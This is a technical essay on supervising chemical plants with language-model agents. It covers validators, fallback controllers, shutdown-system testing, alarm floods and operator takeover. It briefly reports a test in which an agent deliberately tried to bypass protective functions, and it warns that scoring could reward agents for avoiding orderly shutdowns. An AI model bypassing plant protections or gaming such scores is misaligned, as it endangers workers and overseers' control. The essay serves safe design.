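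Validation mattered more when the agent acted often. In the last row, GPT-5 nano could make a new decision every five minutes while a fault lasted, which gave it more chances to do harm. In one scenario, the reflux drum was leaking and the unvalidated agent lowered the drum's level setpoint. The controller drew even more liquid out, and the plant tripped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes with no agent. Validation with the digital twin led to a lower production rate and less demand for reflux, which kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended.

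The result for Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, looks like the strongest evidence for fixed checks, which reduced its stops from 13 to 7. However, blocking bad actions doesn't explain the improvement in the four scenarios where a single pump failed. The unvalidated model did nothing in these scenarios, so a validator would have had nothing to block. With the fixed checks, the model started the standby pump within two and a half minutes. The required record and the feedback probably led it towards a useful action, an explanation that Vyas and Mercangöz suggest but did not test separately.

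The judge did worst with the smallest model and with repeated decisions, where a check was most needed. It approved some proposals that led to trips and rejected others that might have helped. A possible reason is that a model that misreads the plant when proposing an action can misread it the same way when judging that action.

The added simulation rejects any proposed action that would cross a trip limit or reduce the margin by more than 0.2 compared with doing nothing. The margin is 1 at the normal value and 0 at the trip limit. The column's pressure is normally 1.00 bar and its trip limit is 1.35 bar, so a margin of 0.2 is 0.07 bar. If the pressure would peak at 1.10 bar with no action, and pressure is the tightest limit, the simulation rejects any action that would take it above 1.17 bar.

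Two conditions made these tests easier than they would be on a real plant. The twin was an exact copy of the simulated plant, including its hidden faults, so its predictions had none of the errors in the filter example. The simulated clock also stopped while the agent and the validator worked. After the monitor confirms a failed reflux pump, 4.9 minutes (294 seconds) remain before the trip. GPT-5 nano averaged 8 seconds per decision without validation and 118 with the twin. Qwen3 and Mistral averaged 336 and 405 seconds with the twin, so on a running plant an average decision from either model would have come after the trip.

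A validator can approve a good action only if one exists. Vyas and Mercangöz searched a list of permitted single actions for the four scenarios where the plant lost condenser cooling, and found none that kept the plant within its limits. A combination of actions might still have worked, but with only the listed single actions available, the right decision was to call for help or shut down in an orderly way.

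### A stronger model and an idle validator

Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, obtained better results with a stronger model. Alhazmi, who works at the petrochemical company SABIC, tested Claude Sonnet-5, with no special training for the task, on 13 scenarios in the Tennessee Eastman process. Alhazmi ran each scenario three times with different measurement noise. The model could change setpoints, switch on ready-made protective functions, run approved procedures or order a shutdown, but could not move a valve directly.

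The model kept the plant within its hard limits in all 39 runs, whereas basic control did so in 24. This comparison favors the model, because Alhazmi had disabled two protective functions in the basic control, and the model could switch them on. The complete engineered controller, with both functions active, also stayed within the limits in all 39 runs, as did a simple rule table that reacted to alarms and used the same interface as the model.

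The model differed from the rule table in diagnosis. In the 15 runs where basic control tripped, the model identified the true cause every time and the rule table only twice. The model's score counts a run as correct if any of its successive diagnoses was right, so an operator who read only the last one would have received the right diagnosis less often. The model also ran one of the reactant feeds about 19% below the engineered controller's rate, so some of its safety margin came from producing less.

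Alhazmi then measured the validator's contribution by removing it. The validator had two parts: fixed limits on each change, and a simulation that could veto an action. The plant stayed within its limits in all 39 runs without the simulation and in all 39 without any validator. In the original runs, the simulation had never vetoed an action, and the fixed limits had rejected three proposals, all at or barely beyond the edge of the permitted range.

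This shows that the good results came from the model and its restricted interface, as Alhazmi argues. It gives little evidence of how well the validator would stop a dangerous proposal, because the model made none that the validator could recognise. Weaker models ran into the fixed limits more often, up to 27 times, but the test without a validator did not include them. A better test is to feed the validator bad proposals on purpose. In a small test of this kind, OperAItor's fixed checks blocked a deliberately misbehaving agent in 12 of 20 cases, including four attempts to bypass a protective function.

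### Harmless steps that add up

Across Alhazmi's four model configurations, 3 of 156 runs ended in a trip, and none of these trips involved an action the validator had rejected. Two of the trips came from sequences of actions that were each acceptable alone. In one, the model GLM-5.2 tried to correct a disturbance that would have passed by itself, and its successive corrections drained a vessel. The simulation could not reliably catch this because it checked one action at a time and did not include the true disturbance.

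Rosenthal measured the same weakness on a simulated distillation column in July 2026. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, proposed new purity targets every five minutes. Before each one took effect, a validator copied the column's state, simulated 30 minutes of operation and tested the result against nine limits. If a proposal failed, the column kept the last target that had passed.

Under one disturbance, the model began to use the column's falling purity as its new target in 6 of 10 runs. The validator accepted each small step because the column would have been stable at the new target for the next 30 minutes. By the time the validator blocked a step, the last accepted target had already drifted, so the column stayed at that target. The validator reduced the near-worst control error, measured as total deviation from specification over time, from 11.5 to 0.8, but no run that Rosenthal checked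 returned to specification within the hour. Adding an instruction to the model's prompt to hold the original specification eliminated the drift in all ten runs.

A validator can limit this kind of drift by checking the total change as well as each step. If the AI may raise the column's pressure setpoint by 0.01 bar at a time, 12 acceptable steps take it from 1.00 to 1.12 bar. A second rule that allows at most 0.03 bar an hour without approval would stop the fourth step. A rejected target should be replaced with a value that engineers have approved, since the last accepted value may be part of the drift. The plant may need to return to the approved value gradually.

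Rosenthal's validator also blocked many harmless proposals. Of its 590 blocks, 318 replaced a wrong target with the specification of 99% purity, and 221 rejected that specification and then substituted the same value. The other 51 ended the run because no earlier target had passed. Most blocks occurred because the specification was also the upper safety limit, so an overshoot of less than a tenth of a percentage point counted as a violation. A target needs to be at least as far from the limit as the controller normally overshoots.

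The study also suggests which tasks justify the risks of using an agent. The agent had about a third of the error of model predictive control when reaching new operating targets, but about ten times the error when holding the column steady against disturbances. Ordinary control should therefore keep handling disturbances, whatever validator the plant uses.

### The security agencies' advice

In December 2025, CISA and eight partner agencies wrote that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants. Their reasons were that AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and that language models can invent plausible but false information. The advice is voluntary. It covers more than the emergency shutdown, because the agencies use "safety" to mean physical safety wherever a system can harm people or property.

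There is no conflict over the emergency shutdown. In OperAItor and in Alhazmi's tests, the trips acted independently of the language model, which could not change them. A language model that judges another model's proposals is making a safety decision if nothing else checks them. The language-model judge was the least dependable validator in OperAItor, which supports the agencies on this point.

The conflict is over decisions made before a trip. Alhazmi's model decided without a person whether to keep the reactor running as its pressure approached the limit. If the model is wrong, the trip is the only protection left, so this is a safety decision as the agencies use the term. The agencies also advise limiting AI's active control of a plant without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice. Alhazmi disagrees, arguing that the results contradict the view that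 language models are too unpredictable for such a role.

The 39 successful runs weaken the agencies' objection about reliability but don't remove it, because the runs were simulated and engineers had already built the protective functions that solved the problem. The rule table kept the plant within its limits equally well, so a plant can leave the protective action to fixed rules and use the language model to find the cause and propose how to restore production. This keeps the model's clear advantage in diagnosis and follows the agencies' advice as long as a person approves the proposal.

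When a fault occurs that no written rule covers, an operator currently decides what to do. A language model might do better, but Alhazmi's scenarios did not include such faults, and the study did not compare the model with human operators. Until a study does both, the agencies' caution is the better guide for these faults.

### Switching to the fallback controller

The decision to switch must not depend on the AI. The decision module should switch automatically when the plant leaves the smaller recoverable set, when the validator has rejected the last permitted attempt, or when a monitor's reading crosses a threshold that engineers have set for returning to the fallback. CISA recommends such thresholds. The ordinary controllers should also take over if no approved command arrives within a fixed time, because a frozen AI sends no warning. An operator should be able to switch at any moment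 without first proving that the AI is wrong.

As described earlier, the fallback's $I$ term has to start at the value that matches the valve's current position to avoid a jolt. A sudden change in setpoint can also cause a jolt. Suppose the AI has raised the column's pressure setpoint to 1.08 bar, the pressure has settled there, and the fallback's normal setpoint is 1.00 bar. If the fallback starts at 1.08 bar and the setpoint then drops to 1.00 in one step, the error becomes −0.08 bar and the cooling valve immediately opens by 36 percentage points. Lowering the setpoint by 0.01 bar a minute limits each step to about 4.5 points. If the pressure is already close to a limit, however, the fallback should act at full speed despite the jolt.

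When the AI has changed several settings together, the order in which they are reversed matters. If it has raised both the steam and the cooling, the steam has to come down first. Otherwise there would be more vapour than the cooling could condense, and the pressure would rise. Engineers should work out these sequences in advance and practise them in the simulator.

If the fallback cannot hold the plant either, the first step should often be to run at a reduced but steady rate rather than shut down. Alhazmi notes that process accidents concentrate in start-ups and shutdowns, and every shutdown leads to another start-up, the phase in which the Texas City tower overflowed. Stopping a flow can also remove cooling that a reaction needs. Alhazmi's interface includes approved procedures for cutting production in stages of 25% or 50%, lowering the pressure, and moving to the lowest stable rate.

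The way researchers score these tests can reward the wrong behavior. Alhazmi counts an orderly shutdown as a failure, just like a trip. If engineers tuned an agent for this score, it would learn to keep running for as long as possible, even when the condenser has lost its cooling and an orderly shutdown would be much better than a trip.

A deadline keeps the agent's search for a better action from using up the time needed for an orderly shutdown. On the simulated plant, the trip comes 11.7 minutes after a condenser failure is detected. If an orderly shutdown takes 8 minutes (an invented figure), the agent has 3.7 minutes. At the average speeds that Vyas and Mercangöz measured for GPT-5 nano, this is enough for one decision with the digital twin or seven with the fixed checks. After 3.7 minutes, the shutdown has to begin, even if the agent has another proposal ready.

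## Testing the emergency shutdown system

If the monitors, the validator and the fallback controller all fail, the plant depends on the safety instrumented system (SIS). An ordinary controller that stops working disturbs the process, so somebody usually notices. But a shutdown valve may stand open for years, and it looks the same whether or not it would close.

### Hidden failures

Engineers call an SIS failure safe if it could cause a needless trip and dangerous if it could prevent a necessary one. A dangerous failure counts as detected if the equipment's continuous self-checks, called diagnostics, report it. For example, a broken wire sends a transmitter's signal outside its normal range, which the diagnostics detect at once. A blocked impulse line can go undetected because the reading remains believable.

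Shutdown valves are the weak point of the emergency shutdown system. In a typical one, a solenoid, which is an electrically operated pilot valve, supplies air that keeps a spring compressed and the shutdown valve open. A trip cuts power to the solenoid, the air escapes and the spring closes the valve. The valve also closes if the power or air supply fails, but a stuck valve stays open. Kriescher (2025), in *An Examination of the Effectiveness of Proof Testing Regimes*, points out that modern sensors and logic computers have built-in diagnostics but shutdown valves do not, so testing matters most for the valves.

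IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems (SIS) in the process industry, calls for proof tests. *Proof Testing* (Green and Bell, 2017) quotes the standard's definition of a proof test as a periodic test to find dangerous hidden failures, so that a repair can return the system to an as-new condition or close to it. Proof tests miss some failures. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) puts these failures, which only a real demand reveals, in a separate category. A demand is any event that requires the SIS to act.

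### The average probability of failure on demand

Suppose undetected dangerous failures occur at a constant rate $\lambda$, and a perfect test has just shown that the system works. The probability that it has failed by time $t$ is:

$$\text{PFD}(t) = 1-e^{-\lambda t} \approx \lambda t$$

PFD stands for probability of failure on demand, and the approximation is good while $\lambda t$ is below about 0.1. The probability climbs in a nearly straight line until the next test, at time $T$, and then returns to zero. Its average is half its final value:

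$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \lambda t\,dt = \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

A failure is equally likely at any point between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval.

The standard groups the results into safety integrity levels (SILs):

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
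| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

Suppose the column's high-pressure trip has one transmitter, one logic computer and one set of shutdown equipment, which together have 2 undetected dangerous failures per million hours (an invented rate). Testing the trip every year, or 8,760 hours, gives an average probability of 0.0088 that it would fail when needed, which is just inside SIL 2. Testing every three years raises the average to 0.026, which is SIL 1, and the probability reaches about 5% by the end of the three years.

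Plant operators have a strong financial reason to test less often. Green and Bell estimate that an example test requiring a shutdown costs about £137,550, of which £136,000 is lost production.

### Tests that miss failures

The formula assumes that every test finds every failure. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, explains why many tests don't. A complete test can destroy the part, expose workers to toxic or pressurised material, or be impossible while the plant runs. Some tests are also poorly designed. For instance, applying test pressure directly to a transmitter won't reveal a blockage in the impulse line.

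If a test finds a fraction $c$ of the failures, the rest stay hidden until a complete overhaul. With $T_1$ for the test interval and $T_2$ for the time between overhauls, the average becomes:

$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}} = c\,\frac{\lambda T_1}{2} + (1-c)\,\frac{\lambda T_2}{2}$$

For the column, with yearly tests and an overhaul every ten years:

| Share of failures that the test finds | Average probability of failure | Level |
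|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0088 | SIL 2 |
| 90% | 0.017 | SIL 1 |
| 70% | 0.032 | SIL 1 |
| 35% | 0.060 | SIL 1 |

A test that misses one failure in ten nearly doubles the figure, because the missed failures stay hidden ten times as long. The last row is plausible, since Kriescher found published estimates from 35% to 90% for the same test, in which technicians close a shutdown valve completely with the process stopped. Part of the spread comes from disagreement about whether the valve must also seal tightly. Most plants cannot determine the right estimate from their own records, so a calculated SIL often depends on someone's judgement of how good the test is.

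A partial-stroke test moves the valve by 5% to 20% of its travel and back while the plant keeps running. It shows that the solenoid releases the air and that the valve isn't stuck, but not that the valve closes fully, closes in time or seals. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* calculates the benefit for a valve with 0.016 dangerous failures a year, of which partial strokes can find 0.009. With only a full test every four years, the average probability of failure is 0.032. Adding a partial stroke every three months gives:

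$$\frac{0.009\times0.25}{2}+\frac{0.007\times4}{2}\approx0.015$$

Hourly partial strokes would bring it down only to 0.014, because the failures they miss would still go undetected until the full test every four years. Partial strokes also carry risks. In one manual method, an operator holds a switch that cuts the solenoid's power, and holding it too long can shut the plant down. Another method blocks the valve's travel with a mechanical stop, which also prevents the valve from closing if a real emergency occurs during the test.

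### Duplicated channels

A second, identical channel helps if either one can trip the plant. Both must then have failed for the trip to fail, and the average over the interval is $(\lambda T)^2/3$. With yearly tests on the column this is 0.0001, almost 90 times better than a single channel. But if a fraction $\beta$ of failures disables both channels at once, the average becomes:

$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}} \approx \frac{\big((1-\beta)\lambda T\big)^2}{3}+\frac{\beta\lambda T}{2}$$

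If 15% of failures have a common cause, as Norwegian researchers suggested for process transmitters, independent failures contribute 0.00007 to the pair's probability of failing on demand and common-cause failures contribute 0.0013. The total of 0.0014 is only about six times better than a single channel. A third identical channel would barely change it, because nearly all of it comes from common causes.

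IEC 61511 also sets minimum requirements for fault tolerance, however good the calculated figure is. A SIL 3 function must normally keep working after any one device fails, and a SIL 4 function after any two. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) lists these minimums. For SIL 2, the requirement depends on how often demands occur, which matters when an AI changes the way the plant runs.

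### How the Buncefield switch passed its tests

A petrol tank at Buncefield overflowed in 2005 after its gauge froze. An independent high-level switch should have stopped the flow but could not, for reasons the COMAH Competent Authority explained after its investigation.

Rising petrol should have pushed the tank's floating lid against a hanging weight. Lifting the weight raised a magnet, which activated the switch. Technicians could test the switch by raising the magnet with a lever on the outside. In normal service the lever had to stay horizontal, because the switch was disabled if it dropped. The lever worked this way because the same design could also serve as a low-level alarm, which technicians tested by lowering the lever.

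Only a padlock held the lever in place. The manufacturer didn't make this clear, and the installation company apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering, so the company left it off. After each periodic test, the lever was either in the disabled position or free to fall into it.

The test showed, as intended, that raising the lever set off the alarm, but it did not show where the lever had been the day before. The switch could therefore pass every test and be disabled in between. More frequent tests would not have helped, although the formula $\lambda T/2$ would have given a lower probability of failure. The formula covers random failures that a test finds and a repair removes, but this failure came from the test itself.

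The technician should have recorded the lever's position before touching it. A lowered lever would have shown that the tank had been without its last protection, possibly since the previous test. After the test, the technician should have left the lever horizontal, fitted the padlock and recorded both. Green and Bell recommend recording the condition of equipment as found and as left. After the accident, the manufacturer fitted a pin that stops the lever from dropping, which is better than relying on a technician to remember the padlock.

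The gauge stuck 14 times between August 31 and December 11. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle again, and sometimes called the maintenance contractor, who never found the cause. The site's electronic defect log did not include these failures, and the operations manager didn't know how often they happened. Whenever the gauge stuck during filling, the switch was the only automatic protection against an overflow, so the switch was far more likely to be needed than anyone had planned for.

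Supervisors also had a red emergency stop button on their screens. Several of them believed it would close the tank valves, but nobody had ever connected it. They would have discovered this if they had pressed it once during a planned test.

### What to monitor between tests

A plant can track several signs that its SIS is weaker than the calculation assumes. Hauge and Lundteigen (2008), in *Guidelines for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase*, describe most of them, and SINTEF's *Guideline for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (2023) is the current edition. An invented record for the column shows how to read them:

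| Item | Design assumption | Past year | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip bypassed | Never | 77 hours | Probability of failure doubles, to 0.018 |
| Proof test | Every 12 months | 6 months overdue | Average since the last test is 0.013, or SIL 1 |
| Real demands | One in ten years | Two | Chance alone would explain this in about one year in 200 |
| Closing time of steam valve | 15 seconds | 24 seconds | Valve is probably starting to stick |

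A bypass disables a trip so that people can test or repair it, or start up the plant. The trip's probability of failure is 1 during a bypass, so a few days of bypass add more to the average probability of failure than a year of hidden failures. Staff at Buncefield knew by the first week of April 2004 that the tank's previous switch had failed, but they kept using the tank and did not have a new switch fitted until July 1. Averaged over a year, those three months alone give a probability of failure of nearly 0.25, which is too high for any SIL. Hauge and Lundteigen recommend logging every bypass and reporting its status at each shift change. An autonomous plant should also restrict the AI automatically during a bypass, for example by returning the column's pressure setpoint to 1.00 bar.

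The closing time matters because the SIS has to finish acting within the process safety time. In the earlier example of a failed condenser, the pressure took 13 minutes to climb from the trip point to the rupture pressure, so nine extra seconds hardly matter. If another fault raised the pressure by 1 bar a minute, the same climb would take 39 seconds. A steam valve that closed in 15 seconds would leave 24 seconds for the pressure to stop rising, while one that took 45 would close too late. A partial stroke cannot measure the full closing time, so operators should record valve positions during every real trip to measure it. They can then count the trip as a test of the parts that acted.

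Hauge and Lundteigen also compare the number of hidden failures found in tests with the number expected. If 500 smoke detectors each have one such failure per million hours, tests should find about four a year. If they find ten, the assumed failure rate is probably wrong and the detectors should be tested more often. The comparison works poorly for small groups. Five trips like the column's would produce one failure in about 11 years, so finding none in three years is weak evidence about the failure rate, and plants need to pool their data.

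### How an optimising AI can raise the accident rate

If nothing else protects the column after a failed trip, the accident rate is approximately the number of demands per year multiplied by the probability that the safety instrumented system (SIS) fails on demand. Engineers set that probability through design and testing, but the number of demands depends on how the plant runs.

Suppose an AI raises the pressure setpoint to get more capacity from the condenser, staying within its permitted maximum of 1.12 bar. Vapour condenses at a higher temperature when the pressure is higher, so the same cooling water can remove more heat. Suppose also that disturbances push the column from 1.00 bar to its trip point of 1.35 bar once in ten years, and that an excursion 0.1 bar smaller is ten times as common.

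| Pressure setpoint | Rise needed to reach the trip | Demands a year | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 bar | 0.35 bar | 0.1 | 0.0009 |
| 1.05 bar | 0.30 bar | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| 1.10 bar | 0.25 bar | 1 | 0.009 |

The accident rate rises from about one in 1,100 years to one in 110, though every part of the SIS is as reliable as before and the AI has broken no rule. This calculation somewhat overstates the second rate, because when demands are as frequent as tests, they reveal some failures before the tests do. Even after correcting for this, the rate rises more than sevenfold. HSE's rule of thumb is that the demand rate multiplied by the test interval should be much less than 1, and here the product has reached 1.

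At 1.12 bar, the column would have about 1.6 demands a year. IEC 61511 classifies more than one a year as high demand, and a SIL 2 function in this class must tolerate the failure of one device. Changing the setpoint alone would therefore mean that the single-channel trip no longer met the standard.

More frequent testing cannot always make up for more frequent demands on the shutdown system. Lundteigen and colleagues calculated the requirements for a gas flare system with a fixed tolerable accident rate. At two demands a year, its trip needed a probability of failure of 0.005 and a test about every 100 days. At 20 demands a year, it needed a probability of failure of 0.0005, which moves it from SIL 2 to SIL 3, and a test every ten days. They consider such frequent testing unrealistic, and it would also wear out the equipment.

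An AI can also lower the demand rate. If it halved the size of every disturbance, the column would have fewer demands at 1.10 bar than it originally had at 1.00. But operators often install optimisers in order to run closer to the limits once operation is steadier, so the net effect has to be measured.

Counting trips is too slow for this, since even a tenfold increase might produce only one trip in the first year. Smaller excursions are more informative. On the same assumptions, the pressure would pass 1.25 bar once a year with the old setpoint and ten times a year with a setpoint of 1.10. A monitor that counts these excursions could show the change within a few months. If it does, the plant should move the setpoint back or recalculate the SIS requirements before continuing.

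### Keeping the SIS outside the AI's reach

Multiplying the demand rate by the probability of failure is valid only if demands and failures are independent. Suppose the AI's mistakes cause the column's 0.1 demands a year, and one in ten of those mistakes has also raised the trip setting or left a bypass in force. Those cases alone produce 0.01 accidents a year, over ten times the original rate. A better transmitter or more frequent tests would not prevent them.

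The main argument for separating protection from control comes from Koelemij, who assumes that every operator, controller and sensor will eventually be wrong and concludes that autonomous systems "should never become both optimizer and protector". He accepts AI in the control system, provided people limit and monitor it and can override it, but wants protection to remain deterministic and independently validated. The engineering computer that people use to change trip settings also has to be kept separate from the AI, because an AI with access to that computer has access to the safety instrumented system (SIS).

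The formula $\lambda T/2$ is also hard to apply to a learned model. Failure rates for transmitters and valves come from counting failures among many similar devices, such as the 750 devices over ten years in Green and Bell's example. A learned model has no such record, and retraining would produce a different model. A model that misjudges a certain kind of upset also does so from its first day, whereas a valve may work today and stick next month. The formula therefore gives no useful estimate for this kind of error, just as it gave none for the lever at Buncefield.

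AI that only reads data from the SIS is much easier to defend. It could compare a valve's movement with hundreds of earlier strokes and notice that the valve is sticking even if it still passes its test. If it found half of the column's hidden failures within a day, the average probability of failure would fall from 0.0088 to about 0.0044. But people might use a reassuring result to postpone tests. Kriescher's thesis, for example, uses fuzzy logic, a method for calculating with vague expert judgements, to estimate how many failures valve tests find, and suggests that plants could double their test intervals. The model agrees well with conventional calculations, but those also depend on expert estimates, and total failure rates for a shutdown valve differ between databases by a factor of about 12. Until a plant has its own failure data to support a longer interval, AI diagnostics should be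 able to bring a test forward but not delay it.

The best argument for using AI in protection itself is that fixed limits miss some dangerous situations. A high-pressure trip reacts to only one measurement, often late. At Texas City, the faulty level transmitter gave false readings, so a trip set above them would never have acted. Software that compared several measurements could have stopped the feed hours before the explosion. In simulation, the learned rules for ethylene oxide production described earlier took only seconds to recognise failures that no single instrument reveals. An AI could add this ability without weakening the existing trips if it could request a shutdown but never block, delay or reset one.

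If such an AI caught four out of five of the column's dangerous upsets before they reached the trip, and its misses were independent of SIS failures, it would cut the accident rate to a fifth of its original level. False alarms would reduce that benefit. If the AI shut the column down needlessly twice a year, and one restart in 20 led to a new upset, the number of upsets would double and the accident rate would fall only to two-fifths. The benefit would shrink further if the AI used the same transmitters as the SIS, since one false reading could then defeat both.

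This makes a reasonable case for adding an AI that can request a shutdown to a conventional SIS, but not for replacing any part of the SIS with one. Engineers should calculate the SIS requirements as though the AI were absent. If the AI finds a dangerous combination of measurements that people can understand and test, engineers can write it into the SIS as a fixed rule, so that the plant can use the discovery without having to trust the model during an emergency.

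## Showing operators the state of the plant and when to take over

An operator cannot conclude from normal readings alone that the column is behaving as specified. The condenser may be fouling while the pressure stays steady, the AI may be working towards a wrong target, or the monitor that would report either problem may have crashed. The alarm list can be empty in all of these cases.

### What the display has to show

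The main screen should show what the plant is doing, what is controlling it, and which checks are still running. For the example column it might look like this at one moment (the values are invented):

| Item | Display |
|---|---|
| Mode | Steady running, full feed |
| In control | AI chooses the pressure and steam setpoints; ordinary controllers move the valves |
| AI's current aim | Cut steam by 2%, with pressure below 1.08 bar for the next 30 minutes |
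| Pressure | 1.06 bar, rising 0.01 bar a minute; 6 minutes to the operating limit, 29 to the trip |
| Cooling valve | 75% open; a clean condenser would need 60% |
| Monitors | 11 of 12 running; purity check stopped at 14:10 |
| High-pressure trip | In service |

The line on control matters because an operator who thinks the AI is still handling the pressure, after it has handed back to the ordinary controller, may wait for a response that never comes. Stating the AI's aim as a forecast lets the operator check it. In this example, if the pressure keeps rising, it will pass 1.08 bar in two minutes, and the operator will know the forecast was wrong four minutes before the column reaches its operating limit.

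Alhazmi built a similar summary for the language model that supervised the Tennessee Eastman process. The software calculated the margin to each hard limit, the time left to reach it, and where each variable would go if nobody acted. At first, the summary showed operating targets only as setpoints beside their measurements. Once it showed the difference between them, the model met the new product grade in all three scenarios where the grade changed. Operator displays should show this difference too, so that operators facing hundreds of values don't have to calculate it themselves.

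Alhazmi's summary also gave the uncertainty of each trend, and an operator's screen should do the same. If the column's pressure is rising by 0.01 bar a minute, give or take 0.004, the trip is between 21 and 48 minutes away, and showing only "29 minutes" would overstate the precision of the estimate.

The display must also make it obvious when a monitor has stopped. Each monitor can send a counter that goes up with every completed check. If the counter does not change for two minutes, a separate program crosses out the monitor's last result and shows when it stopped. A moving counter proves only that the monitor is running. The plant should therefore also regularly feed the monitor a copy of the data containing a known fault, such as a pressure of 1.40 bar, and confirm that the monitor raises an alarm. The crew at Texas City were reassured when a broken alarm stayed silent, and such a test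 would have revealed that it was broken.

A single overall status is useful if it has three values: "every rule holds", "a rule has failed" and "unknown". One stopped monitor or invalid reading makes the status "unknown". Operators in a remote control room also need to see the age of the data, because a broken connection can leave the last good values on the screen. If the connection breaks, the plant must be able to move to a safe mode without the operators.

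CISA suggests adding charts of an AI's performance to the screens operators already use. This is sensible because operators can easily forget to check a separate screen during a busy shift.

### What deserves an alarm

Two documents guide most alarm systems in process plants: ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, and EEMUA 191, a guide that the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association first published in 1999. The guide's fourth edition, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), adds material on remote sites, according to Plant & Works Engineering's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024).

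ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) repeats the standard's definition of an alarm as indicating a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". Most of what the monitors on an autonomous plant report doesn't meet this test. If the column has switched to its fallback controller and is steady, the operator should know but need not act at once. A condenser that has lost 10% of its effectiveness over ten weeks should be scheduled for cleaning. Dunn and Sands, who co-chair the ISA committee behind the standard, would put such items on a separate list of alerts. Their *How to Solve Common Problems with Industrial Alarm Systems* reports that plants often remove half their alarms when they review them properly. A stopped pressure monitor should trigger an alarm if the operator has to restrict the AI until the monitor is running again.

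Each alarm needs documentation of its cause, the corrective action and the consequence of doing nothing. Dunn and Sands base an alarm's priority on how quickly the operator must act and what the action would prevent, assuming that the other protections work. For the column's alarm at 1.12 bar, the action would prevent a trip, not a rupture. If somebody has bypassed the trip, the same alarm may be the last protection against a rupture, so its priority should rise until the trip is back in service. A guide from the control-system maker Emerson recommends giving high priority to only about 5% of alarms.

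Dunn and Sands consider fewer than 6 alarms an hour per operator very likely to be acceptable, 12 about the most one person can manage, and more than 30 too demanding. They acknowledge that not everybody agrees and that the right number depends on how complicated the responses are. Chemical Engineering gives daily limits of about 150 and 300 alarms, which are nearly the same as 6 and 12 an hour.

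New monitors use up this allowance quickly. The earlier PCA example, with correlated data, produced about seven false alarms a day. Twenty such monitors on one operator's console would produce about 140 a day, almost the whole acceptable rate, even if the plant had no faults.

Many other unnecessary alarms have simple causes. An alarm that keeps switching on and off near its threshold usually needs a wider gap between the values at which it turns on and off, or a delay of a few seconds before it clears. Dunn and Sands cite a survey in which about 30% of alarms active for more than a day came from equipment that nobody needed to run at the time. Software that tracks the plant's mode can suppress these alarms, provided it restores them when the mode changes.

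### Alarm floods at Milford Haven and Toledo

An average alarm rate can hide a short burst of alarms. A console that receives 100 alarms in ten minutes and 44 during the rest of the day averages 6 an hour. The usual threshold for an alarm flood is more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes. Chemical Engineering notes that an operator may manage 10 simple alarms in that time, but not for many such periods in a row. Emerson's target is less than 1% of the time in flood, or about 14 minutes a day.

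The best-known alarm flood preceded the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on July 24, 1994. An electrical storm that morning disrupted the refinery, and a valve at the outlet of a distillation column stuck shut while the control system showed it as open. Liquid filled the column and passed through the relief valves into the flare system, where it overfilled a drum. A pipe broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. Twenty-six people suffered minor injuries.

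According to HSE's 1997 investigation report, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion. They received one every 2.4 seconds, which is 25 times the flood threshold. Priorities gave them little help because the system displayed 87% of its 2,040 alarms as high priority. The report also describes screens that gave no overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down.

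Much the same happened 28 years later at BP's refinery near Toledo, Ohio. On September 20, 2022, a console normally staffed by one operator recorded 3,712 alarms in 12 hours, an average of 52 every ten minutes, according to the CSB. A drum that was supposed to contain fuel gas began to fill with naphtha, a flammable liquid. Its high-level alarm sounded at 6:10 p.m., but the operator did not radio the crew outside until 6:17. The console received 55 alarms in those seven minutes. Two employees drained the drum onto the ground, and the vapour ignited and killed them. The high-level alarm already had high priority and the right colour, so better labelling would not have been enough.

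The plant also lacked a rule for when to stop. The pressure in the crude oil tower had been above its alarm point for about eight hours and had opened relief valves at least 11 times. A procedure written after the accident specifies when operators should shut the tower down or put it into circulation, and the CSB found that it would have required one of these steps before noon. The refinery now tracks alarm floods daily and monthly, according to the CSB's *Board Action Report*. The stopping rule helps more than this tracking during a flood, because it works even if the operator cannot sort out the alarms.

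### Whether a person can take over in time

Engineers can calculate in advance whether an operator has time to take over. Suppose the column's pressure is rising by 0.01 bar a minute. It takes 23 minutes to get from the operating limit of 1.12 bar to the trip at 1.35 bar. Allow 2 minutes for the monitor to detect the problem, 2 for the operator to notice the alarm, 10 to diagnose the cause and 5 for the corrective action to work. These 19 minutes leave 4 to spare. For a pressure that rises by $r$ bar a minute, the spare time is:

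$$t_{\text{spare}}=\frac{1.35-1.12}{r}-(2+2+10+5)$$

| Pressure rise (bar a minute) | Time from 1.12 to 1.35 bar (min) | Spare time (min) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 46 | 27 |
| 0.01 | 23 | 4 |
| 0.02 | 11.5 | −7.5 |
| 0.05 (failed condenser) | 4.6 | −14.4 |

The spare time reaches zero when the pressure rises at about 0.012 bar a minute. A fault that can raise it faster than this needs an automatic response. Switching to the fallback controller is one such response, but if that controller can't hold the pressure either, the cut in feed has to be automatic too.

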